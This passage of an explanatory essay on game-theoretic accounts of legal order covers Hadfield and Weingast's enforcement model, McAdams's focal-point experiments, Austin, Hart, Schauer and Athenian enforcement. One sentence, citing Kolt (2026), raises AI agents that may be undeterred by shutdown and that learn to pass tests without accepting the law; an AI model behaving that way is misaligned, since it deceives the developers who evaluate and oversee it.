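| Equal treatment | Common ideal of the rule of law | Conjecture |
| Impersonal and neutral reasoning | Raz and Waldron on courts | Informal argument |
| Public reasoning and open process | Waldron on argument | Conjecture |
| Some ambiguity is tolerable | Fuller allows imperfect compliance | Conjecture |

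The proof cannot show what would happen if the common logic were not stable, because the buyers in the model never expect it to change.

In their 2014 article, Hadfield and Weingast make the stronger claim that the equilibrium is possible "only if" the institution has attributes of this kind. Truth on the Market also describes the features as required. But an existence proof shows only that one design works, not that every other design would fail. The case for necessity rests on informal reasoning about what a buyer would want to know before joining a boycott. That reasoning is fairly convincing about predictability but much less so about neutrality.

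History could provide better evidence. *Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2013) uses the model to reinterpret several well-known case studies. Cases where order held could show that the attributes and order often occur together, but showing that the attributes are necessary also requires cases where one was missing and order broke down.

### Does coordination produce the rule of law?

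Hadfield and Weingast write, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, that decentralized enforcement under a classification institution produces an order with "several normatively attractive features". They also criticize earlier coordination theories of law for being compatible with a consistent dictatorship, but their own model allows a consistent oligarchy. For example, landowners could have clear, stable and public rules and an impartial judge to hear their disputes, while peasants had no remedy.

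The 2014 article is not entirely consistent about universality. Its main text says that universality requires getting rid of systems of privilege, because such systems are unlikely to win everyone's support, but a footnote limits universality to those whose help is essential to enforcement. The footnote more accurately states what the model implies.

H. L. A. Hart made a related objection to Fuller, arguing that his eight principles were principles of efficiency, which could serve bad ends as well as good ones, and that it was a mistake to call them a morality. Fuller himself included a section on the neutrality of law's internal morality toward substantive aims. Hadfield and Weingast can accept Hart's point more easily than Fuller could, because they don't start from any moral claim. But they therefore need a further argument before they can promise equality or respect for everyone.

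The model does support a connection between being needed for enforcement and being protected. Hadfield and Weingast see something like it in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when many groups shared power and each had reason to want laws that also bound the others. If this is right, peasants gain protection when the people above them start to need their cooperation, and could lose it when that need ends. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that a government able to enforce any rule by itself could do without the legal attributes.

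## Can a public announcement change conduct without any sanction?

A public announcement can change conduct without any sanction when people's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. It has no such effect on someone whose best choice is the same whatever others do. In the yarn town, the dyer's ruling alone gives the seller no reason to pay for a faster carrier, but it may give each weaver a reason to join a boycott, because each wants to join only if the other does.

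### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they had arranged nothing and could not communicate. Over half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. People choose it because each expects the others to choose it, even if it is otherwise no better than the alternatives.

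Finding a focal point takes some thought about other people. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked 88 people to name any flower, and 35 percent said "rose." They asked another 90 people the same question but promised them more money if they matched a stranger's answer, and 67 percent said "rose." Some people in the second group presumably thought of a tulip first but said "rose" because a stranger was more likely to say it.

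An outsider can create a focal point just by mentioning one of the options. Schelling imagined a department store sign suggesting that customers who lose each other meet at the information booth. Customers don't need to respect the management to follow the suggestion, because, as Schelling wrote, "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal." When John Van Huyck and colleagues had pairs of people choose among three equally good ways to match, a suggestion from the experimenters raised the success rate from 40 to 98 percent.

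In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000) argued that law can work in the same way. If a country had no custom about which side of the road to drive on, its government could settle the matter by announcing "drive on the left," even if everyone knew that the police would ignore offenders. Private announcements can do this too, but McAdams thinks law often has an advantage because it usually gets more publicity and because one official rule stands out among many private opinions. Officials whose announcements people follow also gain a reputation for being followed, which makes people more likely to follow their next announcement.

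An established custom is also a strong focal point. If everyone already drives on the right, an unenforced announcement telling them to drive on the left would probably fail.

### Two neighbors and a strip of land

Drivers rarely care which side of the road they use, so they have nothing to argue about. McAdams makes a more ambitious claim about disputes, in which people want different outcomes. He models many disputes as a hawk–dove game.

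Suppose two neighbors, A and B, both claim a strip of land between their gardens. Each must decide whether to insist (the hawk strategy) or yield (the dove strategy) without knowing what the other will do. If only one insists, she gets the whole strip, which is worth 2. If both yield, they split it. If both insist, they quarrel and lose more than the land is worth. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

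| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A insists** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A should yield if she expects B to insist, because 0 is better than −1, and insist if she expects B to yield. There are therefore two equilibria in which one neighbor gets the land, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other. In a third equilibrium, each neighbor chooses at random and insists half the time. Yielding and insisting then both earn 0.5 on average, so neither neighbor can do better by changing. They quarrel a quarter of the time.

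Suppose they both watch a coin toss that decides who should yield. If they follow it, each gets 2 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 1. Nobody has to enforce the result, because the loser would get −1 instead of 0 if she insisted while her neighbor did too, and the winner would get 1 instead of 2 by yielding.

The loser may still regret agreeing to the toss, because she now expects 0 instead of the 0.5 she would have averaged without the coin. But she should yield if she thinks B is more likely than not to insist. In the random equilibrium B insists exactly half the time, so in theory even a weak signal could change her best choice.

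A judge with no power to enforce her decisions could replace the coin. If she rules for B, both neighbors expect B to insist, and A yields to avoid a quarrel, even if A thinks the ruling is wrong. McAdams calls the quarrel a second-party sanction, since it comes from the other party to the dispute. His theory doesn't require state sanctions, but the neighbors must still be able to make trouble for each other.

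### Correlated equilibrium

The coin toss is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced. A coin or a mediator selects a combination of actions, using odds that everyone knows, and each player learns her own action. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by taking that action, given what she has learned and assuming that the others take theirs.

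Telling players their parts in private can support some outcomes that a public announcement could not. If a mediator publicly told both neighbors to yield, each would insist, hoping to get the whole strip. Suppose instead that the mediator speaks to each neighbor privately. One time in five she tells both to yield, and otherwise she tells one to yield and the other to insist, choosing between them at random. A neighbor who hears "yield" thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other heard "insist." Yielding earns her one third on average and insisting earns her nothing, so she yields. The average payoff is still 1, but the neighbors now sometimes split the land.

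The concept explains why people would follow a signal once they expect others to follow it. It doesn't explain why they would expect this, since the neighbors could also both ignore the mediator and go back to choosing at random. McAdams raises this problem about the economist Roger Myerson's work on mediators. He answers that people expect others to follow the mediator's proposal because it is focal, a claim that experiments can test.

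### Where an announcement changes nothing

Suppose the quarrel is less serious, so that each neighbor gets 0.5 instead of −1 when both insist. A now does better by insisting, whatever B does. She gets 2 instead of 1 if B yields, and 0.5 instead of 0 if B insists. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both insist and get 0.5, although each would get 1 if both yielded. They will both insist whether the judge awards the strip to B or tells them to split it.

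McAdams accepts this limit. He also points out that the same dispute can be a hawk–dove game for most people but not for a few. An unusually good fighter may expect to profit from a fight, so a ruling against him will not make him yield. Drivers sometimes cross to the wrong side of the road to take a parking space, because other people bear part of the risk. McAdams thinks the state still needs sanctions for such cases.

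When a prisoner's dilemma is repeated, an announcement can help people solve it. People who expect to keep meeting can cooperate because anyone who cheats risks losing the others' cooperation. But they first need to agree on what counts as cheating. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, give the example of residents who are overfishing a bay. The residents could limit the number of licenses, each person's catch or the number of fishing days. They may all prefer any of these limits to none but disagree about which is best. An announcement can help by singling out one limit, so that each resident expects the others to follow it.

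### A boycott as a coordination game

The weavers face a similar problem. With the earlier figures, a boycott costs each weaver 20, and lasting deterrence is worth 90 to her if the dyer condemns half of the wrongs against her (r = 0.5). Neither weaver can deter the seller alone. Compared with a town without boycotts, the payoffs are as follows.

| | B boycotts | B keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| **A boycotts** | 70, 70 | −20, 0 |
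| **A keeps buying** | 0, −20 | 0, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both weavers to boycott, and also for both to buy. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch their prey only by working together. A should boycott if she thinks there is more than about a 22 percent chance that B will. The dyer's public ruling gives each weaver a reason to think the other's chance of boycotting is higher than that.

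The seller is still responding to a sanction, the loss of two customers, though the dyer does not impose it. The neighbor who loses the strip of land faces an opponent who wants it for himself, while the seller has to worry about a weaver whose own yarn arrived on time. This weaver pays 20 to punish him, and a focal point cannot make that worthwhile if r is below 0.11.

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, review two experiments on games of roughly this kind. In the first, by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter, everyone did best if the whole group chose one option, but choosing it was risky because others might not. The experimenters attached a 10 percent chance of a 200-cent "punishment" to the other option and added 20 cents to its payoff to keep its average value the same. More people then chose the option that was best for the group. McAdams and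 Nadler are cautious about this result because the subjects may have disliked the gamble or wanted to please the experimenters.

In the second experiment, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld had groups of three decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Each member earned more by keeping her money, whatever the others did, even with a small penalty for keeping it. When a group voted for the penalty, its members contributed three times as much as people did with no penalty or with the same penalty imposed by the experimenters without a vote. McAdams and Nadler suspect that some subjects wanted to contribute if others would, so that for them the game was a stag hunt, and the vote showed them that others were willing. If so, the weavers may also need evidence of each other's willingness, which a ruling alone does not provide.

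### Tests in the laboratory

McAdams and Nadler's own 2005 experiment used the payoffs from the dispute over the strip of land, in dollars. Of the 103 undergraduates, eight served as leaders and the rest played about nine rounds, with a new anonymous opponent each time. Some sessions had no message. In others, a spinner or a leader pointed to one of the two equilibria before each round, and the students knew they could ignore it. The instructions did not mention law.

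| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen at random | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz score | 76% |

The figure for students who received no message is the share of their choices that happened to match the message other groups received. The spinner's effect is the best evidence for the theory, because nobody could have thought the spinner was wise or had a right to be obeyed. Leaders seemed to have more influence than the spinner, but the difference was statistically significant only for leaders with high quiz scores, who did hardly better than leaders chosen at random. There were only two sessions of each kind, so differences between the groups of students may also have affected the results.

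Students followed a message to insist less often than a message to yield, but both kinds of message influenced them. They also thought it particularly unfair when an opponent who was supposed to yield insisted instead, which is a little surprising because the instructions could come from a spinner.

With 76 percent compliance, people get only part of the possible gain. If they followed both kinds of message equally often, the average payoff would rise from 0.5 to about 0.64, well short of 1, because a person who insists when she should yield will usually meet someone else who is insisting. The students probably did somewhat better, since they leaned toward yielding.

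For their 2008 article, McAdams and Nadler asked 361 adults to imagine a dispute over a cat that someone had stolen from them and sold to an innocent buyer. Each side could insist on keeping the cat or give in. Some participants read that, under an old court decision, the buyer was now the owner. All participants knew that the police and courts would do nothing.

The researchers compared two versions of the dispute, which differed only in what happened if both sides insisted. In the hawk–dove version, the cat went to a distant shelter that might destroy it, which the instructions valued at −$200 for each side. Learning about the court decision reduced the share of people who insisted from 44 to 27 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the cat went to a responsible new owner, which was worth $50 to each side. Learning about the decision made almost no difference in this version, where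 66 percent insisted without it and 64 percent with it.

McAdams's theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between the law's effects in the two versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the dispute over the cat was hypothetical. Participants who said they had chosen what they deserved almost entirely ignored the law. McAdams and Nadler also gave 92 law students an imaginary contract negotiation. They report that a default rule, which applies only if the parties have not agreed on something else, also worked as a focal point.

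In an experiment by Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, players gave private advice to their successors in a game where the two sides preferred different equilibria. The advice had a strong effect even though the opponents did not hear it, which raises the question of how much common knowledge an announcement needs. But the advisers earned more if their successors did well, so the successors had a reason to trust them that they would not have had with a spinner.

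### When people ignore a recommendation

Van Huyck and colleagues also tested recommendations that favored one side. Each player played six times with changing partners, and each pair could coordinate on payoffs of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When the experimenters recommended the same unequal outcome every time, more than half of the players ignored the recommendation and kept choosing the equal split. When the recommendation alternated, so that each side received the larger payoff three times, all the players eventually followed it.

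The equal split was probably a competing focal point, and taking turns made the unequal recommendations acceptable. This gives some support to Hadfield and Weingast's conjecture that a common logic lasts longer if it doesn't favor particular people. But people sometimes accept an unequal proposal. Schelling asked subjects to imagine that one person had lost $16 and another had found it, and that both would get nothing unless they agreed on how to divide it. A mediator proposed $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, and every subject accepted. The stakes were imaginary, though, and the subjects may have thought the loser deserved more of the money.

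Researchers disagree about how unequal payoffs can be before a focal point stops helping people coordinate. McAdams and Nadler suggest that it would hardly matter if one player received $100 and the other $99. In the same year, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich argued in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that "even minute payoff asymmetry may yield large coordination failures." If Crawford and his colleagues are right, people in a dispute may often fail to find a focal point by themselves. They would then have more use for an explicit ruling, although Van Huyck's players show that they might not follow it.

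It is also unclear how many real disputes are hawk–dove games. McAdams and Nadler think many are, because both sides usually want to avoid a fight, a shouting match or an expensive lawsuit. Eric Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, complains that game-theoretic models of social norms seemed able to explain too much. These models are good at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behavior, he writes, but less good at showing that rational people will cooperate. Laboratory experiments can show that a signal works when the payoffs have the right form, but researchers still have to measure the payoffs in actual disputes.

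### Other effects of an announcement

Law can change behavior in ways that do not depend on its sanctions. Scholars call these effects expressive, and focal points are only one way to explain them. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams's 2015 book, *The Expressive Powers of Law*, combines the coordination theory with a theory of law as information. In work with Dhammika Dharmapala, McAdams argues that people can learn from a new law what legislators know about a risk. A smoker might conclude from a smoking ban that cigarettes are more dangerous than she had thought. McAdams has also argued that laws reveal which behavior the public disapproves of.

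Cass Sunstein and Robert Cooter focus on how law changes social norms. Sunstein argues that a legal statement can change what people think is acceptable. Cooter suggests that if people trust officials to predict what others will do, officials can move a society from one pattern of behavior to another by announcing the change. He also thinks that some citizens have internalized a duty to obey the law.

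These explanations make different predictions about a person acting alone. Someone who smokes alone at home might quit after learning about a health risk, or because she feels a duty to obey. A focal point gives her no reason to quit, because she has nobody to coordinate with. A spinner can create a focal point even though it carries no information about health or public opinion. In a real town, several of these effects could occur together. The dyer's ruling might also convince the weavers that late deliveries are worse than they had thought, although Hadfield and Weingast's model does not require this.

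The largest recent study, *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023), measured social norms in experiments with 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Participants read short descriptions of acts subject to a legal cutoff, such as a minimum age, and were paid according to their answers about the social norm. The study found that laws can change norms. The results fit a model in which people care what others think of them because of their conduct. An earlier working paper by Lane and Nosenzo, also titled *Law and Norms*, used about 800 subjects and found that laws influenced norms often but not always, with effects that varied by scenario.

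A common way to measure norms is to pay people for guessing how others will judge an act. This is a coordination game, so the legal threshold could be a focal point for the guesses even if nobody's moral views had changed. Lane and colleagues got similar results with different methods of measurement, which reduces this concern. But they studied judgments about conduct, and people may judge an act more harshly without giving it up. Changes in conduct are harder to attribute to an announcement, because real laws usually come with penalties and with any respect people have for the authorities. McAdams and Nadler used laboratory experiments for this reason.

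## Is law a coordination device or a command backed by force?

Law in a modern state is usually both a coordination device and a command backed by force. People learn from a statute what to expect of one another, and police officers stand ready to arrest those who ignore it. The threat of arrest explains a good deal of obedience, but whether officers carry it out depends partly on what they expect other officers, judges and citizens to do.

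### Commands and sanctions

In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined a law as an expression of a sovereign's will about how people should behave, normally backed by a threat of punishment or a promise of reward. His follower John Austin gave a simpler, harsher version of the theory in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). Austin defined a law as a general command, and a command as a wish expressed by someone able and willing to harm those who disregard it. He defined the sovereign as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else.

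By this definition, the dyer in the yarn town does not make law, because she cannot harm the seller herself and the weavers who could are not her officers. Austin would have classed her rulings as "positive morality," as he did international law.

Bentham noticed that a ban on theft involves two laws, one telling everybody not to steal and another telling judges to punish thieves. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen later treated the instruction to officials as primary. For him, a law is a norm directing officials to apply a sanction under certain conditions, and "do not steal" is only a convenient summary for everyone else. Each official's authority comes from a higher norm, and the highest written norm is usually a constitution. Kelsen thought lawyers must presuppose a further "basic norm," that people ought to follow the constitution. He added that a legal system loses its validity if people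 mostly ignore it.

### Hart's objections

H. L. A. Hart attacked these theories in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman demands money from a bank clerk, the clerk is obliged to hand it over, but we would not say he has an obligation to. Hart argued that Austin's sovereign differs from the gunman only in making threats over a larger territory and more regularly, so Austin cannot explain the difference between being obliged and having an obligation.

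Many laws also do not look like commands. A law requiring two witnesses for a will does not order anyone to make a will. Nobody punishes a person who uses only one witness, but her will has no legal effect. Hart distinguished this invalidity from a sanction, though Austin's defenders could call it one. A ban on theft would still make sense without a penalty, but the two-witness rule would not exist if wills with one witness were valid.

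Habit also cannot explain how power passes from one ruler to the next. Suppose a king dies after a long reign and his eldest son issues an order that afternoon. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the son, yet his order is already law if people accept a rule that the eldest son inherits the throne.

Hart argued against Kelsen that treating every law as an instruction to officials hides what the law is for. A tax and a fine may both lead an official to collect $100 from someone, but only the fine implies that she did something wrong.

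Hart's own theory combines two kinds of rules. Primary rules impose duties, such as the duty not to steal. Secondary rules are about the primary rules. They include a rule of recognition, which identifies the rules that count as law, and rules for changing the law and deciding whether someone has broken it. In the yarn town, "yarn more than four days late is a breach" is a primary rule, and the practice of treating the dyer's word as final is a secondary rule.

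Hart also thought that some people must take what he called the internal point of view, which means using a rule as a standard for judging their own conduct and criticizing other people's, and not just for predicting punishment. An observer might notice that cars usually stop at red lights, but a driver with the internal point of view treats the red light as a reason to stop. She doesn't have to approve of the rule morally, since Hart allowed that people may accept rules out of tradition or long-term self-interest. He thought a legal system can exist if citizens mostly obey, for whatever reason, and officials accept its secondary rules as shared standards.

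### Law as convention

One explanation of why officials all accept the same rule of recognition draws on *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, Lewis defined a convention as a pattern of behavior that nearly everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. There must also be an alternative that they would have followed if everyone else had, and all of this must be common knowledge. Driving on the right is a convention because drivers would have been just as willing to drive on the left if everyone else did.

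Gerald Postema applied this idea to law in a 1982 article. If a judge used her own test for which statutes are valid, her decisions would keep being overturned and lawyers could not advise their clients. Each judge therefore wants to use the test that the others use. Similarly, citizens need to predict how officials will read the law, and officials need to know how citizens will understand it.

Leslie Green and others have objected that much law does not solve coordination problems. A man who wants to kill his business partner will still want to when he learns that other people don't commit murder. Even the rule of recognition may not be a convention in Lewis's sense. Many American judges think they should follow the Constitution because it is democratic or wise, not merely because other judges follow it.

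The objection about murder is less damaging if the people who punish are the ones coordinating. Hadfield and Weingast's theory can then accept Green's point about wrongdoers, because only the weavers need to coordinate and the seller simply fears their boycott. The objection about judges remains, because a judge who follows the Constitution out of conviction may do so whatever her colleagues do.

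### Schauer's case for coercion

In *The Force of Law* (2015), Frederick Schauer tried to restore force to the center of legal philosophy. He accepts Hart's argument that law without coercion is possible, but he thinks philosophers have focused too much on finding features that every conceivable legal system must have. Some birds cannot fly, yet a book about birds that left out flight would miss something important. Nearly all the legal systems we know use coercion, and Schauer wants to explain why.

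Schauer's explanation is that people obey the law for its own sake less often than philosophers have assumed. Most of us would refrain from murder without a statute, so our restraint isn't evidence of respect for law. Better evidence comes from cases in which a person sees no moral or selfish reason, apart from the penalty, to do what the law demands. One example is a pedestrian facing a red light on an empty road at three in the morning. If she waits only when a police officer might be watching, she is avoiding the penalty rather than obeying the law for its own sake. Schauer thinks many people, including government officials, behave like her.

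How common such people are is an empirical question. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of Schauer's book and of McAdams's book on law's expressive powers, Rasmusen (2015) doubts that penalties are even the typical reason people comply. Herzog (2017), in *Democracy, Law, Compliance*, argues against looking for one general theory, because different people obey different laws for different reasons, including respect for democratic decisions.

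In *The Problem of Social Order* (2017), Hadfield objects that Schauer and McAdams both treat law mainly as rules that a government makes and enforces. This leaves out places where the government is weak or missing, including many poor countries today and rich countries early in their history. She also rejects the choice between coordination and coercion, because without a strong government, coercion itself depends on coordination among ordinary people. She suggests that this may be true even with one.

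### Who makes the police enforce the law?

Schauer's pedestrian obeys because she expects a police officer to fine her. The officer and the judge who hears the case must each decide whether to enforce the rule. If they enforce it only because their superiors would punish them for refusing, we still have to explain why the superiors would punish them. David Hume saw this difficulty in the eighteenth century, when he observed that rulers are always outnumbered and must depend on opinion.

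Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, use game theory to model the problem as a "Game of Life" that includes every person and everything each person could do. A new statute adds no actions to this game. Enough strong people could put a thief in a cell with or without it. If people also care only about physical outcomes and the statute gives them no new information, any set of strategies that is an equilibrium with the statute is also an equilibrium without it. The statute can then change behavior only by moving people from one equilibrium to another.

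For example, a country might have a law requiring everyone to pay 12.27 percent of their income in tax. If taxpayers, judges and jailers all behaved as though this law existed, the tax would get paid even if nobody had passed it. As real cases, Mailath and colleagues mention that people in California kept applying Mexican law long after the United States took the territory and that, conversely, shops in Connecticut openly sold contraceptives despite a statutory ban. They also describe the imprisonment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War as a case of everyone ignoring the Constitution. That example is more debatable because the Supreme Court upheld the order excluding them from the West Coast, so one could also say that the body in charge of classifying conduct had classified it badly.

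The economist Kaushik Basu similarly argued in a lecture that an effective law works by creating a focal point, without changing anyone's payoffs (summarized in LSE's *The Amartya Sen Lecture 2015*, 2015). In *The republic of beliefs*, he includes politicians, judges and bureaucrats in the game as self-interested players, whereas traditional law and economics often takes their behavior for granted.

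Expectations can support real force. Suppose the yarn town hires ten constables. Obeying an order takes effort, which lowers a constable's payoff by 1, and losing her job lowers it by 5. A constable who refuses an order loses her job only if at least five of the other nine follow the order to remove her. If she expects all the others to follow orders, she obeys, because she would lose 1 by obeying and 5 by refusing. If she expects them all to ignore orders, she refuses, because she would keep her job either way. The same orders from the same mayor can therefore be obeyed in one town and ignored in another, depending on what the constables expect of each other.

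Mailath and colleagues say that someone has authority over an outcome if she can bring it about by what she says, given how others respond. In one of their examples, a frail Mafia don orders a subordinate to kill an informer. The subordinate could overpower the don, but he expects other members to kill him if he refuses. The order is a command backed by force, much as Austin described, and the force exists because the members coordinate on what the don says.

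Mailath and colleagues recognize that a law might make people feel guilty or fear God's punishment, but their argument depends on leaving such motives out, which Hart would question. In the example of the constables, if five of the ten followed orders out of duty, whatever the others did, each of the other five would lose her job by refusing. All ten would then obey, and the mayor could no longer end up helpless. Hart's committed officials might therefore explain why force is reliable even if most officers care only about their pay.

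### Would a powerful state keep to the rule of law?

In Hadfield and Weingast's account, law needs attributes such as stability and openness because the weavers must be persuaded to join boycotts. A mayor with obedient constables can punish the yarn seller without the weavers' help. He can also seize a rival's warehouse on an invented charge. If the weavers then decide that his rulings are erratic, he can still enforce them, because he doesn't depend on the weavers' support.

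Hadfield and Weingast's *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?*, quoted on Econlib, concludes that the rule of law is an equilibrium only if private enforcement is an important part of the system. If the mayor needed witnesses to testify, jurors to convict and merchants to stop dealing with offenders, he would have to be more careful, because these people could refuse.

In her review *What's "Private" about the Rule of Law?*, the legal scholar Lisa Austin (2016) concludes that if the need for people's cooperation helps keep a government lawful, then enforcement methods that bypass this cooperation could weaken the rule of law. For instance, police who once had to persuade a suspect's neighbors to talk might now learn the same things from his phone records.

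The regress argument complicates this view, because no mayor enforces anything by himself. He needs his constables, and they need to know whom to arrest and whether their colleagues will help, so his orders must be clear to them. But the orders don't have to be public, and the yarn seller doesn't need a chance to argue against them. A secret police force can coordinate very well. How much a ruler is restrained seems to depend on how many people he relies on and how closely their interests resemble everyone else's. A large conscript army might restrain him more than a handful of private debt collectors would.

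A ruler may also keep to the law to win an election or borrow money cheaply. Hadfield and Weingast could answer that voters and lenders are also private actors who can withhold support, but if every outside pressure on a ruler counts as private support, their claim becomes very hard to refute. The economist writing on Econlib thinks their claim fits England, where shared expectations about property law helped prepare the way for Magna Carta in 1215. The barons who confronted King John also had soldiers, so the case fits a theory based on force about equally well.

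### What exactly is the equilibrium?

Levinson (2017), in *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order*, accepts that game theory can show how obeying the law is compatible with self-interest, but he argues that it cannot predict or explain "the size and shape of cooperative equilibria." It therefore cannot explain how actual legal systems arise and change, or why they have their particular institutions.

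People might coordinate on each rule separately or on the legal system as a whole. A city can stop enforcing its parking rules without anyone starting to drive on the wrong side of the road, which suggests that the rules are separate equilibria. In the yarn town, by contrast, a single missed boycott ends support for all the dyer's rulings. A weaver who dislikes one ruling therefore has a reason to enforce it anyway, whereas if people supported each ruling separately, she could ignore that one and keep the rest. Game theory allows both possibilities, and which one a model produces depends largely on what the modeler assumes about people's beliefs.

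McAdams replied to Levinson and the other commentators in the same Law & Social Inquiry symposium (2017). His theory has a fairly good defense, because he never offered focal points as a complete explanation of legal order. McAdams and Nadler present them as one influence on behavior alongside sanctions and legitimacy, whose importance they do not dispute. Researchers can test this claim one rule at a time by examining the payoffs in a particular type of dispute. The defense works less well for Hadfield and Weingast, who want to explain legal order itself. Levinson asks them why a society would end up with the order in their model rather than another.

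### Evidence that could separate the theories

The theories make different predictions when only one part of the legal system changes.

| Change | If people fear sanctions | If people are coordinating | If people accept the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police stop working, but the rules stay public | Crimes that only police could punish increase | People keep following rules that help them match others | Little changes |
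| A person is alone and sure that nobody will find out | She breaks the rule if it suits her | The rule gives her no reason to comply | She complies |
| Officers come to believe that their colleagues will ignore orders | More people break the law once arrests fall | Enforcement may collapse suddenly | Committed officers carry on |

Denmark provides a rough test of the first prediction. In September 1944, the German occupiers arrested much of the Danish police force, leaving the country with only an improvised watch corps for the rest of the occupation. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenæs reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement, in which the victim usually knows who did it, rose much less. The rise in robbery supports Schauer. The smaller rise in fraud and embezzlement suggests that people still feared penalties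 that did not depend on detective work, such as losing a job or facing a court after the war. But an occupied country is unusual in many ways besides its lack of police.

Acceptance is harder to test, because a person who accepts a rule and a person who fears getting caught may behave the same way for years. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers designing AI agents that take Hart's internal point of view, since sanctions such as shutting an agent down may not deter a system whose motives differ from ours. He warns that developers may have the same difficulty distinguishing agents that have accepted the law from agents that have learned to pass the test.

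The examples from California and Connecticut do not help decide between the theories either, because they show only that a statute's text can differ from what people do, which Kelsen and Hart both allowed for. Better evidence for the coordination theory would come from a place where enforcers lost confidence in one another while the rules, the penalties and their own opinions of the law stayed the same. If enforcement then collapsed, neither the size of the penalties nor the officials' sense of duty could easily explain it.

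## How did Athens and medieval Iceland enforce rulings without police?

In classical Athens and medieval Iceland, courts decided who was in the wrong but left the winner to carry out most judgments, with whatever help he could get from relatives, neighbors and allies. An Athenian winner could seize the loser's property, and anyone who wrongly blocked him risked a fine. An Icelandic court could take away the loser's legal protection and make it an offence to help him. Both had classification institutions and a good deal of decentralized enforcement, but neither fits Hadfield and Weingast's model exactly.

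### An Athenian sues his guardian

Demosthenes, later the most famous orator in Athens, was seven when his father died and left property worth about 14 talents of silver in the care of three guardians. Demosthenes claimed that they eventually handed over little more than one talent. In about 364 BC he sued one of them, Aphobus, for ten talents, or 60,000 drachmas, at a time when a skilled worker earned perhaps two drachmas a day. The details come from Demosthenes's speeches, which give only his side.

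Athens had no public prosecution service. Any citizen could prosecute certain offences against the community, but in a private suit like this one the victim had to bring the case himself. A public arbitrator decided in Demosthenes's favor, Aphobus rejected the decision, and the case went to a jury.

A claim this large normally went before 401 jurors. They were male citizens over thirty, drawn by lot from a pool of 6,000 who had sworn to vote according to the laws. No judge told them what the law meant. Each side spoke for a time measured by a water clock, and a clerk read out the laws and testimony that side had chosen. The jurors then voted by secret ballot without formal discussion. They found against Aphobus, and in a second vote they set the damages at ten talents instead of the one talent his side proposed. Demosthenes said that if he had lost, he would have owed a sixth of his claim.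 That risk discouraged false complaints, which do not arise in the yarn town.

Demosthenes still had to collect the money. Aphobus stripped his own house and moved to the neighboring city of Megara. When Demosthenes went to take possession of a farm, Aphobus's brother-in-law Onetor turned him away, claiming the land as security for his sister's dowry. No officer came to remove Onetor, so Demosthenes had to bring a second suit, for ejectment, in which a losing defendant owed the state as much as he owed the plaintiff. Athenians who owed the state money lost their rights as citizens until they paid. No record survives of how the second suit ended.

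Neighbors could affect a seizure too. In another speech from the same period, a ship's captain complains that men collecting a judgment against him raided his farm while he was away, although he had arranged to pay. Neighbors' slaves raised the alarm from the rooftops. One man came but would not enter the house without its owner. Another stopped the raiders from taking the captain's son, whom they had mistaken for a slave. A collector who went beyond what the court had awarded therefore risked resistance from bystanders, which he could hope to avoid by staying within the award.

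Demosthenes told a jury that laws were only writing and could not come running when a victim shouted for help. He said their strength came from the jurors' willingness to support them.

### Writing the laws on a wall

Athenian democracy collapsed twice in the late fifth century BC. The Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, voted to abolish it in 411, and a group called the Thirty took power with Spartan support in 404. Between 410 and 399, commissioners collected the city's scattered laws and republished them. After democracy returned in 403, the Athenians displayed laws on a public wall and made them harder to change. A new law needed the approval of a separate panel of lawmakers, who first heard appointed speakers defend the existing law.

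*Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast, 2015) argues that the city's institutions made its rulings common knowledge and gave ordinary people a reason to enforce them. Athens' rules correspond roughly to the legal attributes as follows.

| Athenian rule or practice | Legal attribute |
|---|---|
| Officials may not apply an unwritten law | Clarity and publicity |
| No law may single out an individual unless 6,000 citizens approve it by secret ballot | Generality |
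| New laws take effect on the day they pass, or later | Prospectivity |
| Appointed speakers defend the existing law before any change | Stability |
| A person who proposes a law must also repeal any law that conflicts with it | Consistency |
| Nobody can appeal a jury's verdict | A single final answer |
| Both sides argue their own case in public | Openness |

The size of the juries may have helped too. If 55 percent of eligible citizens would condemn an act, and jurors voted independently, a random jury of 11 would condemn it about 63 percent of the time, and a jury of 401 about 98 percent. A large jury was therefore a fairly good guide to what most citizens thought, and a winner might need their help. But a skillful speech could sway hundreds of jurors at once, so real verdicts were less predictable than this calculation implies.

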